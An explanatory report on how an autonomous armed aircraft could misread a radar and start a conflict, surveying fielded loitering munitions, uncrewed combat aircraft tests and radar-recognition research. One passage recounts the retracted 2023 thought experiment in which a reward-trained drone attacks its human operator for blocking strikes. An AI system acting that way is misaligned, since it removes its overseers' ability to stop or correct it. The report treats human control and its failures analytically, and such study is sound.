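# How an autonomous aircraft could start a conflict by mistake, and why lost records make it harder to stop

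## What is the scenario, and what does a reader need to know first?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Militaries want such weapons partly because software reacts faster than a person, and partly because an autonomous aircraft can continue its mission if it loses radio contact with its operators. Both properties are risky in a crisis between states that are not yet at war. An aircraft may mistake a harmless signal for the start of an attack and fire before anyone can stop it. If the other side then destroys the aircraft, the data that would explain the mistake may be lost, leaving both governments to decide what to do next without knowing why the shooting began.

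### The scenario

The following case is fictional. States A and B both claim a strait and have forces there. State A sends an uncrewed aircraft to patrol it. Jamming has cut the aircraft's data link, so its operators ashore can't see its sensor data or send it orders. One of B's patrol ships, 40 km away, begins to track the aircraft by radar. The aircraft's software classifies the signal as a fire-control radar about to guide a missile, and the aircraft launches an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the radar's signal. The missile hits the ship and kills sailors. B's forces shoot the aircraft down over deep water. A's government announces that the aircraft malfunctioned.

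People in B have little reason to trust that announcement, and A's own engineers may be unable to tell whether it is true.

A missile flying at one kilometre a second, roughly three times the speed of sound, would cover the 40 km in 40 seconds. To protect itself by attacking the radar, the aircraft would have to do so within that time, before anyone could confirm that a missile is coming.

Four steps in this chain need to be examined separately: the classification of the radar, the decision to fire, B's response, and the search for an explanation. Different evidence applies to each, and a failure at one step does not make a failure at the next inevitable. A wrong classification does no harm if A's rules forbid the aircraft to fire, and B's leaders have more reason to hold back if someone can show them what went wrong.

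### Radars, and the weapons that home in on them

A radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes from objects. A search radar covers a wide area. Its antenna typically rotates once every few seconds, so the beam touches any one aircraft only briefly on each turn, and the crew gets an approximate position that is already a few seconds old. That is enough to show that an aircraft is there, but it is usually not precise enough to hit it. A fire-control radar tracks a target precisely enough to guide a weapon to it. It keeps a narrow beam on the target, or returns to it many times a second, and it usually works at a higher frequency, which gives a sharper beam from a small antenna. The distinction is less clear in modern radars, because one that steers its beam electronically can search a wide area and track several targets at once.

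Lock-on means that a radar is continuously tracking one target. A receiver on the target typically detects this as a change from short, widely spaced bursts to a steady or rapidly repeating signal. Aircrews treat lock-on as a serious warning because many missiles need such tracking before launch or during flight. It does not prove an intention to fire, because a ship's crew may also lock on to identify an aircraft, to practise, or to warn it off, and the signal may look the same in every case.

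Two different mistakes could therefore explain the launch in the strait. The crew may have been using a search radar that the aircraft's software mislabelled when it compared the signal with its stored list of known radars. Or the crew may have switched on a fire-control radar with no plan to shoot, in which case the software identified the radar correctly but wrongly classified it as a sign of a missile attack. Better signal recognition would help prevent the first mistake but would do little to prevent the second, because identifying a radar doesn't reveal whether the crew plans to shoot.

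An aircraft can also detect a ship's radar well before the radar detects the aircraft. The pulse weakens with the square of the distance on its way out, and the echo weakens again on its way back, so the echo at the ship falls in strength with the fourth power of the distance. Doubling the range cuts the signal at the aircraft to a quarter and the echo at the ship to a sixteenth. Over a busy strait, an aircraft will pick up many emitters (sources of radio signals) whose operators have not noticed it, and receiving a radar's signal is weak evidence that anyone is aiming at the aircraft.

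Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio exchange that friendly forces use to recognise one another. One side transmits a coded query, and a transponder on the other aircraft or ship replies automatically. A correct reply identifies a friend, but silence does not prove hostility, since the other craft may be neutral, or a friend with a broken transponder or an out-of-date code. IFF could not have prevented the strike in the scenario, because B's ships would not answer A's military code even when tensions were low. The patrol ship's silence was therefore no evidence of what its crew meant to do.

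An anti-radiation weapon is a missile or loitering munition that homes in on a radar's signal. A loitering munition is a flying weapon that searches an area for a target and destroys itself in the attack. The weapon's seeker can follow the radar's signal without transmitting anything itself. If the crew switches the radar off, the weapon loses the signal, although some types can fly on to the last position they recorded. These weapons were designed to destroy equipment, but on a patrol ship the antenna is close to the people who operate the radar, so a strike could also injure or kill them.

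### Human control in, on and out of the loop

Specialists describe human control over a weapon in terms of a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves the shot. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself, but an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without an operator. The Congressional Research Service, the research body of the US Congress, notes that the US categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is, so a fairly simple machine can be fully autonomous.

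States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and usage varies even within the United States. The Pentagon's policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the revised version counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further intervention, even when an operator supervises it. Others reserve the word for weapons that nobody supervises. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published while a further update of the directive was pending, says that people routinely conflate the various terms, which could affect how forces deploy the weapons.

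The degree of control can also change during a flight. A's designers may have intended an officer ashore to watch the aircraft and stop a bad shot. Once jamming cuts the link, that officer can no longer do either, and cannot call the aircraft home. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, discuss this difficulty in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. If political circumstances change while the aircraft is out of contact, it continues under instructions that its own government may no longer want it to follow.

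The US Department of Defense foresaw part of the problem in the 2012 version of its directive, since replaced by the 2023 version, which barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets when communications fail. An aircraft built to that rule would not have fired in the strait. But the rule covered only semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets an operator has already selected, and the aircraft in the scenario was built with more autonomy than that. US policy also does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, although officials and foreign leaders often cite such a requirement (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

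A working data link would not have guaranteed a better outcome, because an officer with 40 seconds to decide and a screen that reads "missile radar" might well have approved the shot. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts that humans made the final decision to fire in both cases, trusting incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators partly blamed automation bias, the tendency to hand one's judgement over to a machine. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar, writes that in many systems that nominally keep a human in or on the loop, the person formally approves the action but has little real chance to intervene.

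### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Escalation therefore depends partly on the participants' opinions, and a state can escalate a conflict by crossing a threshold it doesn't know the other side has set.

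Escalation is usually divided into accidental, inadvertent and deliberate, and the first two differ in what the state intended. Horowitz and colleagues call escalation accidental when a state commits an escalatory act unintentionally, through a technical malfunction, human error or incomplete control over its forces. They call it inadvertent when the state intends the act but does not know that it crosses an adversary's red line. They do not define deliberate escalation, but RAND uses the term for cases in which a combatant knowingly raises the intensity or scope of the fighting to gain an advantage, avoid defeat, or punish or warn the enemy.

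On these definitions A's strike looks accidental, because A's leaders did not want to attack a ship that was only watching. Yet they did choose to deploy the aircraft, arm it, accept that it might lose its link, and set the conditions under which it would fire. If those conditions were met exactly, the aircraft did what it was programmed to do and did not malfunction. Horowitz and Scharre explain in the CNAS paper that an autonomous system may work as programmed and still do something its commander would not have wanted a human in the same position to do. A human captain can act on an instruction such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war", but software needs the exceptions written out beforehand, and no commander can foresee all of them.

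RAND's scheme counts as accidental escalation both operators bombing the wrong target and leaders failing to set appropriate rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may use force. So the strike can still be an accident even if responsibility lies with the people who wrote the aircraft's rules rather than with the aircraft. The term fits less well if A's leaders sent the aircraft despite having test results that showed frequent false alarms, because B would then have some justification for treating the deaths as a risk A had knowingly imposed.

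The other acts in the scenario fall into different categories. A sent the aircraft intentionally. But if A saw the flight as a routine patrol and B saw an armed autonomous aircraft in the strait as intolerable, A had escalated inadvertently before anyone fired a missile. B's captain may also have escalated inadvertently by ordering the crew to track the aircraft. B shot down the aircraft deliberately, whether for self-protection or punishment. Horowitz and colleagues also describe catalytic escalation, in which a third party hacks one state's weapon and uses it to attack another. B's investigators could not rule that out either, because the aircraft was out of contact with its owners when it fired.

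Each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. RAND recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, clearer thresholds against inadvertent escalation, and better rules, training and command arrangements against accidental escalation. Retaliation by B might discourage A's leaders from ordering another attack, but it cannot deter an attack they never ordered, and it may convince them that B is the one escalating.

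### The four phases of an AI-powered military crisis

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* for an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) and security. In it, she proposes dividing an "AI-powered military crisis" into initiation, action, effect and response.

Initiation is the source of the trouble, which may be a technical failure or a government's use of an AI-enabled system. She divides technical failures into errors in the AI model that engineers can identify, errors that they cannot identify, and signals distorted by natural causes. She classifies government uses by whether they disrupt another system's function or destroy it, and by whether they are intentional, accidental or unauthorised. The action is what the military platform then does. The effect is the harm, and the response is what the injured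 state does about it, from limiting the damage to retaliating. If the response also relies on AI-enabled weapons, they could fail too and start the sequence again.

In the strait scenario, the misread radar is part of the initiation, the launch is the action, the sailors' deaths are the effect, and the destruction of the aircraft is the response. The jamming may be an intentional disruption by B, in which case the crisis would have two sources, one on each side.

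The model has no separate phase for the search for an explanation, which works backward through the events. B's officials see the launch and count the dead before they try to work out the initiation, including whether the shot was a signal from A's leaders or an accident. Sisson observes that states see both technical failures and government decisions as actions by a military platform. Human-commanded forces raise the same question, but a captured pilot can at least answer it. With the aircraft gone, the best evidence would be a diagnostic log recording what it sensed and computed, which orders it received and what it did. Without such evidence, a false account is hard to expose. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, has published the more general argument that lying is easier when a technology leaves little trace of planned wrongdoing.

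Sisson's model is a way of sorting possibilities. She says it is not meant to prove or predict anything, and that there is no widely accepted method for estimating the probability of such a crisis.

### Has it happened?

No public record appears to describe an event in which an autonomous aircraft misread a radar during a crisis, fired first, and was then lost together with the evidence. Parts of this scenario have occurred. The Patriot shootings of 2003 involved a mistaken classification and deaths, but people decided to fire, the victims were on the same side, and the crews and their equipment remained available to investigators. Uncrewed vehicles have figured in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz, according to the CNAS paper, but without an autonomous first shot. In 2011 a US RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran, and the Iranian government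 obtained the wreck, whereas the aircraft in this scenario is lost in deep water.

Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no accidental war, though accidents had raised tensions between states many times. Their statement covers wars of every kind, so it is weak evidence about autonomous aircraft in particular. Newer research has no more cases to draw on. Sun considers the data on real AI failures in military settings insufficient to calculate probabilities, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds that researchers still lack the evidence to assess empirically how AI affects stability between nuclear powers.

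No case has been documented, but one could have occurred without becoming public, because militaries do not publish every loss. A government that had lost an aircraft in this way could say little more than that it had malfunctioned. Outsiders could not easily tell that announcement from a cover story for an intended attack.

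## Which aircraft can already find and attack a radar on their own?

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that dates from around 1990, can search an area for a radar and attack it with no human decision after launch. No government has publicly shown a larger, reusable aircraft, like the one in the strait scenario, doing the same. The United States, Turkey and Australia have test-fired missiles from such aircraft, but these were air-to-air missiles, and the US Air Force says a person will authorise every shot. As of December 2026, the main components of the scenario's aircraft exist separately, but there is no public evidence that anyone has combined them.

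### The Harpy

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned company, builds the Harpy. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm research institute, traces the weapon to Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon. Israeli forces there used decoy drones and anti-radiation missiles together to attack air defences. With the Harpy, a single aircraft could circle until a radar came on and then attack it.

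The crew programs the area in which the Harpy may attack, then launches it from a canister on a truck or ship. It flies there by satellite navigation or along a preset route, then turns on a receiver and circles while it searches for radar signals. When a signal matches one of the frequencies specified before launch, the Harpy homes in on the source and dives into it with an explosive warhead. If the radar shuts down, the Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling, according to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023). A newer version, the Harpy NG, can also carry several pre-programmed scenarios. If it can't find its preferred target, it moves on to a secondary one or ditches in a designated place.

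The people who launch a Harpy therefore choose the area and the signals but need not know that a radar is there, which IAI advertises as an advantage. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, drawing on Scharre's book *Army of None*, explains that an ordinary anti-radiation missile gives its user less freedom, because a person directs it and it has only a short flight in which to find its target. Watts and Bode's catalogue lists an endurance of nine hours for the Harpy, so the weapon could act on a commander's instructions many hours after they were given. The catalogue also mentions a later data link for choosing targets remotely, so Harpys in service may differ in how far their operators can intervene.

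Public descriptions suggest that the Harpy, unlike A's aircraft, does not infer whether a missile attack is coming. It attacks a radar that matches its instructions, whether the crew is aiming at something, training or keeping watch. A government would normally launch it after deciding to destroy radars, and would be unlikely to send it on a peacetime patrol. The Harpy is good evidence that a machine can carry out the search and the attack, but poor evidence that any state would let a machine judge, during a crisis, whether it was under threat.

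IAI's brochure *HARPY* (October 2025) says the weapon has more than 40 years of operational experience. That would put it in service by 1985, which is hard to reconcile with SIPRI's account of a first generation developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) says the Harpy was unveiled in the early 1990s. IAI's brochure also claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but names no engagement.

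Watts and Bode list China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users of the Harpy, besides Israel. China bought its Harpys in 1995, according to DIMSE, a database of Israeli military exports. Observers spotted them in a Chinese exercise in 2002. When they were due for an upgrade in Israel in 2004, the US government demanded that Israel seize them, but Israel returned them to China without the upgrade.

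Taiwan has built a similar weapon, the Chien Hsiang, with a reported range of 1,000 km, compared with the Harpy's 200 km. Its maker planned to produce 104, and in 2023 Watts and Bode expected it to enter service some time after 2025. They describe promotional material in which the weapon attacks what appears to be a Chinese aircraft-carrier group. China and Taiwan, which face each other across a disputed strait, have both invested in weapons that find and attack radars.

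### The Harop, and why its autonomy is hard to establish

IAI's later Harop gives the operator a much larger role. It flies by itself to a holding area. The operator then directs it to the target area, picks a target on its video feed and orders the attack. The Harop then tracks the target and dives. SIPRI reports that the operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact and send the Harop back to circling, or order it to destroy itself. If a weapon like this had been flying over the strait, an officer could at least have looked at the patrol ship before approving a strike.

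That safeguard depends on a working data link. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) advertises immunity to satellite-navigation jamming, which would help the weapon determine its position. That immunity would not by itself keep the video feed running, because the video travels over a different radio link.

Sources disagree on whether a Harop can also hunt radars without its operator. SIPRI wrote in 2017 that the Harop had a fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for attacks on air defences, in which it behaved much like an anti-radiation missile. Watts and Bode cite analysts who say the same, but the only sensors they list for it are cameras. IAI's 2025 Harop brochure mentions a camera seeker and a person in the loop, but no radar seeker. The company's *MINI HARPY* (2025) brochure calls that smaller weapon the only loitering munition with both kinds of seeker, which would be false if the Harop also had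 both. The Harop on sale today may have no radar seeker, or IAI may prefer not to advertise one.

The Mini Harpy's radar seeker can find an emitter and point the camera at it, so that an operator can inspect the target and approve the attack. Watts and Bode also cite a report that the aircraft can attack an emitting target fully autonomously. The two kinds of attack could look identical from outside, so knowing that the weapon was a Mini Harpy may not be enough to tell whether a person approved the attack.

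Combat use has not settled whether these aircraft can find and attack a radar on their own. Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in April 2016 and hit six targets, including a bus carrying volunteers. An Armenian defence spokesman said seven people on the bus died. According to SIPRI, the Azerbaijani operators reportedly kept a human in the loop. Azerbaijan used Harops again in 2020 to destroy air defences. Turkey, Morocco and India have also bought the Harop, and India used anti-radar munitions against Pakistan in May 2025.

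Most of what outsiders know about these weapons comes from the companies that sell them. Watts and Bode worked from brochures, ministry statements, press reports and social media, and caution that they can't say whether armed forces use the autonomous functions. Manufacturers have reasons to call a weapon "fully autonomous" to one customer and stress human control to another.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

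A loitering munition is poorly suited to patrols because it is small and usually does not come back. A's aircraft more closely resembles the uncrewed jets that several countries are developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. The US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). In June 2026 it ordered two types into production, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance. It plans to buy more than 150 of this first generation before the end of the decade, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

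Both aircraft have fired a missile. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert in California. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, reports that the missile was inert and the target was digital, existing only as data. In November, a YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile from an internal weapons bay at another digital target. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, explains that carrying missiles inside keeps the aircraft harder to detect by radar.

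These tests provide little evidence about attacks on radars. The AIM-120 is not an anti-radiation weapon, and firing at a digital target can't test how well an aircraft tells a harmless signal from a dangerous one. The tests do show how the operator and the software divide the work. In the July test, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026), the aircraft's software sought out the target, locked on and computed an intercept course. A supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then released the missile.

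US policy has no general ban on autonomous weapon release, as Horowitz has pointed out, although New Atlas attributes the human order to a US protocol that forbids it. The Air Force has, however, committed not to allow it in this programme. Its press release on the July test, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that an operator keeps command of them at all times. In the same release, General Dale White, who manages the programme, says the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

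The two statements are compatible if a person approves each shot and the software handles the other steps. They would be harder to reconcile if a pilot could set the parameters in advance and let the aircraft fire at any target that met them. The release also does not explain what the aircraft would do if jamming cut the link to its operator.

One response is to bring the operator closer to the drone. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, reports that the Air Force has demonstrated control of a YFQ-44A from an F-22 fighter. A short link between two aircraft is generally harder to jam than a long one to a ground station. But the pilot giving the order must also fly their own aircraft, and may be under threat too.

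Turkey and Australia fired missiles from comparable aircraft before the United States did. Turkey's Kızılelma shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile in a test announced in November 2025. It is not clear from public accounts how much its operators decided. The following month, Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120. Boeing, its maker, said the MQ-28 had received authorisation from a crewed E-7A radar aircraft. Neither test involved an attack on a radar.

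China displayed several uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. A parade can show that the airframes exist, but not how well their software works. The Chinese government has published little about who would authorise the use of their weapons, so outside estimates of their autonomy are based on weak evidence.

Europe's programmes are mostly at an earlier stage. General Atomics has announced plans to build variants of its aircraft in Germany. The French manufacturer Dassault Aviation is developing an uncrewed combat aircraft to accompany the F5, the next version of its Rafale fighter. In January 2026 it announced a partnership with the French start-up Harmattan AI, which is to develop AI for both aircraft (Dassault Aviation, 2026).

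### A drone finds a radar for a Rafale

The partnership's first result is closer to the strait scenario than any of the missile tests, because the target was a radar. On 13 July 2026 the two companies announced that a drone had located the radar from several dozen kilometres away and sent its position to a Rafale F4, which simulated a strike. The drone carried NAMIB, a device that detects, identifies and locates radio emissions, especially those from air defences. Development had begun only that January, according to Dassault Aviation's *NAMIB, the New Electronic Warfare Payload Successfully Completes a Collaborative Flight* (2026).

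Nobody fired a weapon. In a real attack of this kind, the Rafale's crew could decide whether to strike, but they would rely on the drone to locate the radar and perhaps to identify it. If the drone had mislabelled a search radar, the crew might act on the error in good faith, much as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

Press reports often describe the device as AI. OECD's *AI-Enabled Drone and Rafale Jet Demonstrate Collaborative Electronic Warfare Strike*, an entry in a public AI incident database, calls it "AI-powered" in a machine-written summary. Dassault's announcement presents the project as part of an effort to bring autonomy into air combat, but never states that AI identified the radar. Software can match signals against a stored list without machine learning. The announcement gives no error rate and no count of the other emitters in the area, so it shows only that the device worked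 once, under conditions the companies chose.

### Autonomous target selection in Ukraine

The most direct reports of machines choosing whom to attack come from the war in Ukraine, although the drones involved were not hunting radars. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 test near Bakhmut in which ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If his account is right, this was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people.

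The account comes from someone who makes drones and benefits from a reputation for advanced technology. The deaths alone could not confirm it, because a remotely piloted drone can kill in the same way. Confirming it would require the drones' records or testimony from people with no stake in the product.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in 2025 that Russia was using an attack drone called the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets with AI. The agency represents one side in the war, but it published details of the drone's components, which give its claim some support. A processor that can recognise images shows what a drone could do, but does not establish that software, rather than a person, chose the target in a particular attack. Investigators have made a stronger claim about a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

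These reports suggest that armed forces at war will let aircraft choose their own targets when jamming makes remote control unreliable. Their relevance to the scenario is limited, however, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, so neither had to worry that one mistaken strike would start a war between them.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

A widely repeated story about an autonomous aircraft attacking air defences describes a test that never happened. In 2023 a US Air Force officer told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated test of an AI-enabled drone. In his account, the drone had to destroy missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each attack. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it came to treat the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator.

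The society later added a correction stating that the case was a "thought experiment" meant to illustrate how such a system could go wrong. Willison (2023) reproduces the correction, and Bode and Watts (2023) also record the retraction. The result did not come from a drone flight or a simulation. The story illustrates a recognised concern about training software on a badly chosen goal, but it is not evidence of how any existing aircraft behaves. It also describes a different failure from the misread radar in the strait.

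### Status in December 2026

| System | Status | What it detects | Who authorises the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | Fielded; sold to at least four other states | Radar signals | The people who launch it, by setting the area and the signals in advance |
| Harop (Israel) | Fielded; used in combat | Objects seen by camera; sources disagree on radar signals | An operator, who can abort; SIPRI also reports an autonomous mode |
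| Chien Hsiang (Taiwan) | In production; service entry expected after 2025 | Radar signals and objects seen by camera | Possibly nobody after launch |
| YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A (United States) | In production; each has fired a missile at a digital target | Aircraft, in the tests so far | A human operator, according to the Air Force |
| Kızılelma (Turkey) | Has shot down a target in a test | Aircraft, in the test | Unclear from public accounts |
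| MQ-28 (Australia) | Has shot down a target in a test | Aircraft, in the test | The crew of another aircraft, according to Boeing |
| Chinese uncrewed combat aircraft | Displayed in public | Not established | Not established |
| Dassault's uncrewed combat aircraft (France) | Planned | Not established | Not established |
| Drone with NAMIB, and Rafale F4 (France) | Demonstrated once, with a simulated strike | Radar signals | No real attack; the Rafale has a human crew |
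| Drones in the Bakhmut test (Ukraine) | One reported use in combat | Targets within a chosen area | Nobody after launch, according to a drone maker |
| V2U (Russia) | Used in combat, according to Ukraine | Objects seen by camera | Possibly nobody after launch, according to Ukraine |

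## How does an aircraft decide that a radar is hostile, and why does it err?

An aircraft's receiver measures radio pulses. Its software then works out which pulses belong together, what kind of radar sent them, what that radar is doing and how dangerous it is. An error at any step can carry through to the next. Better equipment and training data can reduce most of these errors, but not a misjudgement of the radar crew's intention.

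### From pulses to a threat level

The standard record of a radar pulse consists of its arrival time, frequency, width (how long it lasts), direction and strength (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026, *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*). The record does not include the sender's identity, and over a busy strait the pulses of many radars arrive mixed together.

The software first sorts the pulses into separate emitters, which engineers call de-interleaving. If one radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds (millionths of a second) and another every 700, the receiver might record pulses at 0, 100, 800, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,200, 2,900 and 3,000 microseconds. Older methods look for gaps that recur. A gap of 1,000 links the pulses at 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and a gap of 700 links the others. These methods work badly if a radar varies its timing or the receiver misses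 pulses. If the receiver missed every second pulse from the first radar, it would measure a gap of 2,000 microseconds, which might match a different radar.

The software then compares each emitter with its library, the stored list of known radars. An entry typically gives ranges for the frequency, the pulse width and the interval between pulses. If the measurements fit several entries, the software must choose the closest, report the ambiguity or assume the most dangerous candidate. An alternative to the library is a neural network trained on many labelled signals. It classifies either the raw signal or an image of how the signal's frequency changes over time. The network can use details that the library leaves out, but engineers can check a library entry more easily than they can explain the network's output.

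The software then assesses whether the radar is in searching, tracking or missile-guidance mode. It infers tracking from the change in signal at lock-on, which may be hard to detect if the radar steers its beam electronically. Some air-defence systems transmit an additional signal when they guide a missile, which is stronger evidence of an attack than tracking alone.

Finally, the software assigns a threat level, typically based on the radar's type, its mode and the signal's strength, which roughly indicates distance. In a crewed aircraft, the pilot usually sees a symbol on a display and hears a warning tone. Designing the software to rank every doubtful signal as dangerous does little harm there, since the pilot can look again. This is much riskier in an aircraft like A's, which can launch a missile based on the threat level.

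### Sources of error

Civil and military radars often have similar signals. Ships' navigation radars and many fire-control radars operate around 9 gigahertz, so an aircraft can't tell a fishing boat from a warship by frequency alone. B's patrol ship probably also carries an ordinary navigation radar. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of emitters is growing and that software-controlled radars can change their signal from one pulse to the next, which defeats methods that rely on regular patterns.

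Both sides may also own the same type of radar. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both operate the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, so correctly matching a signal to the S-300's radar in the library does not show whose radar it is. One possible remedy is to recognise the individual transmitter by small manufacturing differences that affect its signal. White and colleagues tested this with 12 radio transmitters of one model, bought in a single batch. They recorded radar-like pulses from the transmitters in an echo-absorbing chamber and added noise afterwards.

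Engineers express the strength of a signal relative to noise in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two are equally strong, at 10 dB the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, and at 25 dB it is about 300 times as strong. White and colleagues scored their classifiers with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that falls when a classifier misses examples of a class or wrongly assigns other signals to it. Their best network scored above 0.98 at 25 dB. At 10 dB it scored 0.71 on a plain pulse and 0.57 on one that sweeps across frequencies, and at 0 dB it did little better than guessing.

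Those scores come from a single receiver channel and a single recording session, so the network may have learned features of the recording as well as of the transmitters. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) warns that methods for rejecting unknown transmitters may become unreliable on a new receiver. The technique also requires an earlier recording of each transmitter, so A's aircraft could not recognise the patrol ship's own radar unless A's forces had recorded it before.

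Noise hides weak pulses, and reflections off the sea, a cliff or another ship distort strong ones. A reflected signal reaches the aircraft slightly late and from a different direction, so the software may count it as a second emitter. In *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) found that a change in the balance between direct and reflected signals makes it harder to identify a transmitter and to verify that it is genuine. Agnihotri and Kaur simulated missing pulses and found that the F1 score of their basic model fell from 0.80 to 0.75 when the share of lost pulses rose from 10% to 30%.

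However, noise probably did not cause the mistake in the strait, because a radar that points a narrow beam at an aircraft 40 km away usually produces a strong signal. Noise causes more trouble when the radar is distant or its beam points elsewhere.

Libraries also go out of date, because someone has to record each new signal, analyse it, add it to the library and load the new version into the aircraft. Militaries have good reason to keep some radar modes for wartime, so that adversaries can't record them in peacetime. An aircraft might therefore first detect a mode when an attack begins, or when a nervous crew with no plan to shoot tries it out during a crisis.

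A neural network may also lose its ability to recognise old signals if engineers retrain it only on new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026) compared 18 remedies on 54 radar waveforms, introduced in ten batches. Methods that kept samples of the old data did best. Combining the most useful techniques gave an F1 score of 66.2% when the network was trained on each new signal once, and 74.2% when it was trained on each one five times. These scores come from the easier version of the test, in which the software was told which batch a signal belonged to. An aircraft on patrol would not have this information. A conventional library avoids catastrophic forgetting because adding one entry leaves the rest unchanged.

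An adversary may also deceive the receiver. White and colleagues note that one software-controlled transmitter could imitate several radars at once. A rival or a third party might provoke an attack on a harmless ship by imitating a fire-control radar. *IriSig-Spoof* (2026) reports a test of detection software on real recordings of imitated satellite signals, sent from a transmitter that was not in the training data. The best method rejected about 86% of the imitations and let the rest through. Satellite signals differ from radar pulses, so this figure may not apply to radars.

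### Tests on simulated radars

Most public research on radar recognition uses simulated data. Agnihotri and Kaur explain that security rules and export controls keep real military recordings out of publications. Armed forces with their own recordings may have better classifiers than the published ones, but outsiders can't check.

In *AIMC-Spec*, Cocks, Dreo and colleagues (2026) simulated pulses with 30 types of modulation, the way a pulse's frequency or phase changes while it lasts, and trained five existing neural network designs to identify the type. The best design was correct for 74.3% of the pulses at +6 dB, where the signal is four times stronger than the noise, and 57.4% at −6 dB, where the noise is four times stronger. On the 15 types that vary in frequency, which are easier to tell apart, the same design reached 91.3% and 81.2%. The scores would probably have been lower if the simulation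 had included reflections as well as random noise.

Earlier papers reported much higher accuracy, often above 90% at similar or worse noise levels, but on private data and with fewer types to choose from. One simple network scored 96.7% at −6 dB when its designers tested it with six types. Cocks and colleagues measured 24.1% for the same design at the same noise level with 30 types. The comparison isn't exact, because they changed how the network converted signals into images, but an accuracy figure means little without the types the network had to choose from. Modulation is also only one clue to a radar's identity. Civil and military radars both use pulses that sweep steadily across frequencies, so even perfect recognition of this pattern would not show which kind of radar had sent it.

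Another approach is to let the software reject pulses it is unsure about. The same team that studied forgetting built a classifier that does this by measuring its own uncertainty (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026, *ELC*). On simulated radar data, it rejected about 20% of the pulses overall. Among those it accepted, the share it classified correctly rose by up to 46% at −20 dB, where the noise is 100 times stronger than the signal. The researchers used one rejection threshold for all noise levels, so the classifier may have rejected far more than 20% of the weakest signals. They also caution that rejecting pulses does not improve the underlying model. On an armed aircraft, this approach would be useful only if the aircraft held fire whenever the classifier was uncertain.

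Both tests assume that the pulses have already been sorted correctly. Agnihotri and Kaur tested the sorting itself on a public simulated dataset, with up to 110 transmitters per file and about nine active at any moment. Their software, which was not given the number of transmitters in advance, achieved a best F1 score of 0.58. This does not estimate how A's aircraft would perform, because military receivers can observe a transmitter for longer and combine more sources of information. But a classifier that works well on clean, separate pulses may do worse when the sorting step has assigned pulses to the wrong radar.

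### Signals the software has never met

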